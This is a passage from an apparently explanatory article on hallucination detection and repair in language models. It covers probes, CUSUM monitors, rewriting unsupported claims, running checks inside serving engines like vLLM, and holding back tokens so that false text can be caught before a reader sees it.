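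The gain also disappeared on Omni-MATH, a harder set of problems. Accuracy was 16.60% with the controller and 16.67% without it, and the controller increased token use by 2.1%. After recalibration, the system intervened in only 4.6% of solutions. It corrected two wrong answers and made three correct ones wrong. Ettifouri and colleagues suggest that the model may lack the ability to solve these problems, whereas the monitor checks for repetition and drift. They could not rule out that the monitor missed the errors or that the repair failed.

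### Repairing a false claim

Regenerating a false fact works only if the model has a reasonable chance of getting it right the next time. If a model dates the opening of the Forth Bridge to 1896 in 97% of its attempts and gives the correct year in the rest, five new attempts have a 14% chance of including the correct year, and the system must then recognise it. Errors that occur by chance in sampling are therefore easier to repair than errors the model repeats consistently.

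*Token-Guard* (2026) describes a check that scores each candidate token before the system accepts it. The score combines the token's probability with the similarity between its hidden state and the average hidden state of the text so far. A confident false date would probably pass. If the model gives the false year "96" a probability of 0.97 and "90" a probability of 0.03, and both fit the earlier text equally well, "96" gets the higher score.

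The probe can also be used to change the model's hidden states directly. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that pushing the hidden states along the probe's learned direction never produced factual output in any of seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, even those where the probe detected hallucinations. A direction can distinguish doubtful dates from sound ones, for example, without encoding the correct date.

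When a source is available, a system can repair a claim after the answer is complete. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares deleting unsupported claims with rewriting them. In one example, a claim combined an unsupported date with a correct prison term. Deletion removed both, while rewriting kept the prison term. But rewriting left more hallucination than deletion according to each of three automatic judges. Rewriting reduced the share of answers labelled as hallucinated by 28, 21 or 2 percentage points, depending on the judge. Another version replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a source sentence about its menu, which was supported but useless.

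### Checking inside a serving system

These experiments mostly handle one response at a time, but a commercial serving engine combines the next step of many users' responses into one batch. The batch changes constantly as responses start and finish, so running a probe requires tracking which hidden state belongs to which user's response. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software that does this tracking and runs probes during generation.

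The software can run a probe immediately or with a delay. An immediate check makes generation wait for the result, so the probe can stop the response. A delayed check reads copies of the hidden states from a queue, which doesn't slow generation, but the model may have written more text by the time the result arrives.

If an immediate check takes too long, the operator can let the response continue, which lets some text through unchecked, or stop it, which causes false alarms whenever the probe is slow. In vLLM, a widely used serving engine, waiting for one user's probe also delays the other requests in the batch. Even an immediate alarm in vLLM takes effect at least one token late, and a few tokens late under heavy load.

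Delayed checks can lose evidence. Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe that took about twice as long per token as the model did. Discarding hidden states when the queue was full let generation continue at normal speed but lost about half of the states, while keeping them all slowed generation to about half speed. For a CUSUM with independent scores, losing half of the tokens would halve the evidence per generated token and roughly double the detection delay.

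A fast probe adds little computing time, at least in Khatri's small test. On a laptop running GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds to a step of about 47 milliseconds. Khatri did not measure the added time on a graphics processor, where each step is much shorter and the probes would take a larger share. The attention monitor of Bar-Shalom and colleagues added 6% to 8% to the generation time of Llama-2-13B. Most of that extra time went to extracting the attention weights and updating the monitor's data, not to the monitor's own calculation.

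### Holding back the latest tokens

If a system displays text a few tokens behind the model, the detection delay becomes a short wait for the reader.

The laptop generates about 21 tokens a second, or one every 47 milliseconds, so holding back 12 tokens delays the text by about 0.56 seconds. At 40 tokens a second, the delay is 0.3 seconds. The reader waits only once, at the start, and the system can release the last 12 tokens together when the response ends.

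Users may also barely notice the wait after the start. In an example from *TokenFlow* (2025), a paper on serving systems, a server can generate 40 tokens a second for users who need only 20 to 30, so unread tokens accumulate in a buffer. The monitor could use that buffer without adding further delay.

The earlier example monitor needed an average of 12 tokens to raise an alarm at a threshold of 6.91. If the hallucination lasts and the sum starts at zero, holding back 12 tokens catches the error in time in only 62% of cases. Reaching 90% requires holding back 21 tokens, or about one second on the laptop. A longer wait doesn't help if the hallucination ends before the sum reaches the threshold.

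Holding back whole sentences may work better than holding back a fixed number of tokens. In the Forth Bridge response, the rule that waits for three high scores raises its alarm at token 17, "still". Holding back three tokens hides "96 and still" but leaves the reader with "It opened in 18". Holding back the whole second sentence, which is 11 tokens long, lets the system remove it and keep the correct first one. But the reader also loses the true statement that trains cross the bridge.

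### Cutting off sound text and leaving false text

If the system shows each token as soon as it is generated, stopping at token 17 gives the worst result. The reader has already seen the false date and misses only the true words after it. Once false text is on the screen, marking or correcting it is more useful than stopping, unless the model is likely to build further errors on it. Stopping also leaves it unclear which of the displayed claims caused the alarm.

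This problem hardly matters for mathematics if the user sees only the final answer. The main harm is then the loss of correct solutions, and how many are lost depends on what the system does after an alarm. A false alarm always loses the correct answer if it ends the solution, but may not if it triggers a second attempt. Ettifouri and colleagues' system intervened in 339 solutions to MATH problems, changing only 28 from right to wrong and 53 from wrong to right. Abstaining on all 339 would have lost every answer that was originally right, including those 28, and corrected none.

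In long factual answers, a reader may spend a moment checking a wrongly marked word, while a wrong stop can remove several paragraphs. The same probe could therefore use a low threshold for marking text and a much higher one for stopping. None of these experiments measured how readers respond to marks or stops. Readers might ignore frequent marks, or trust unmarked text more than they should.
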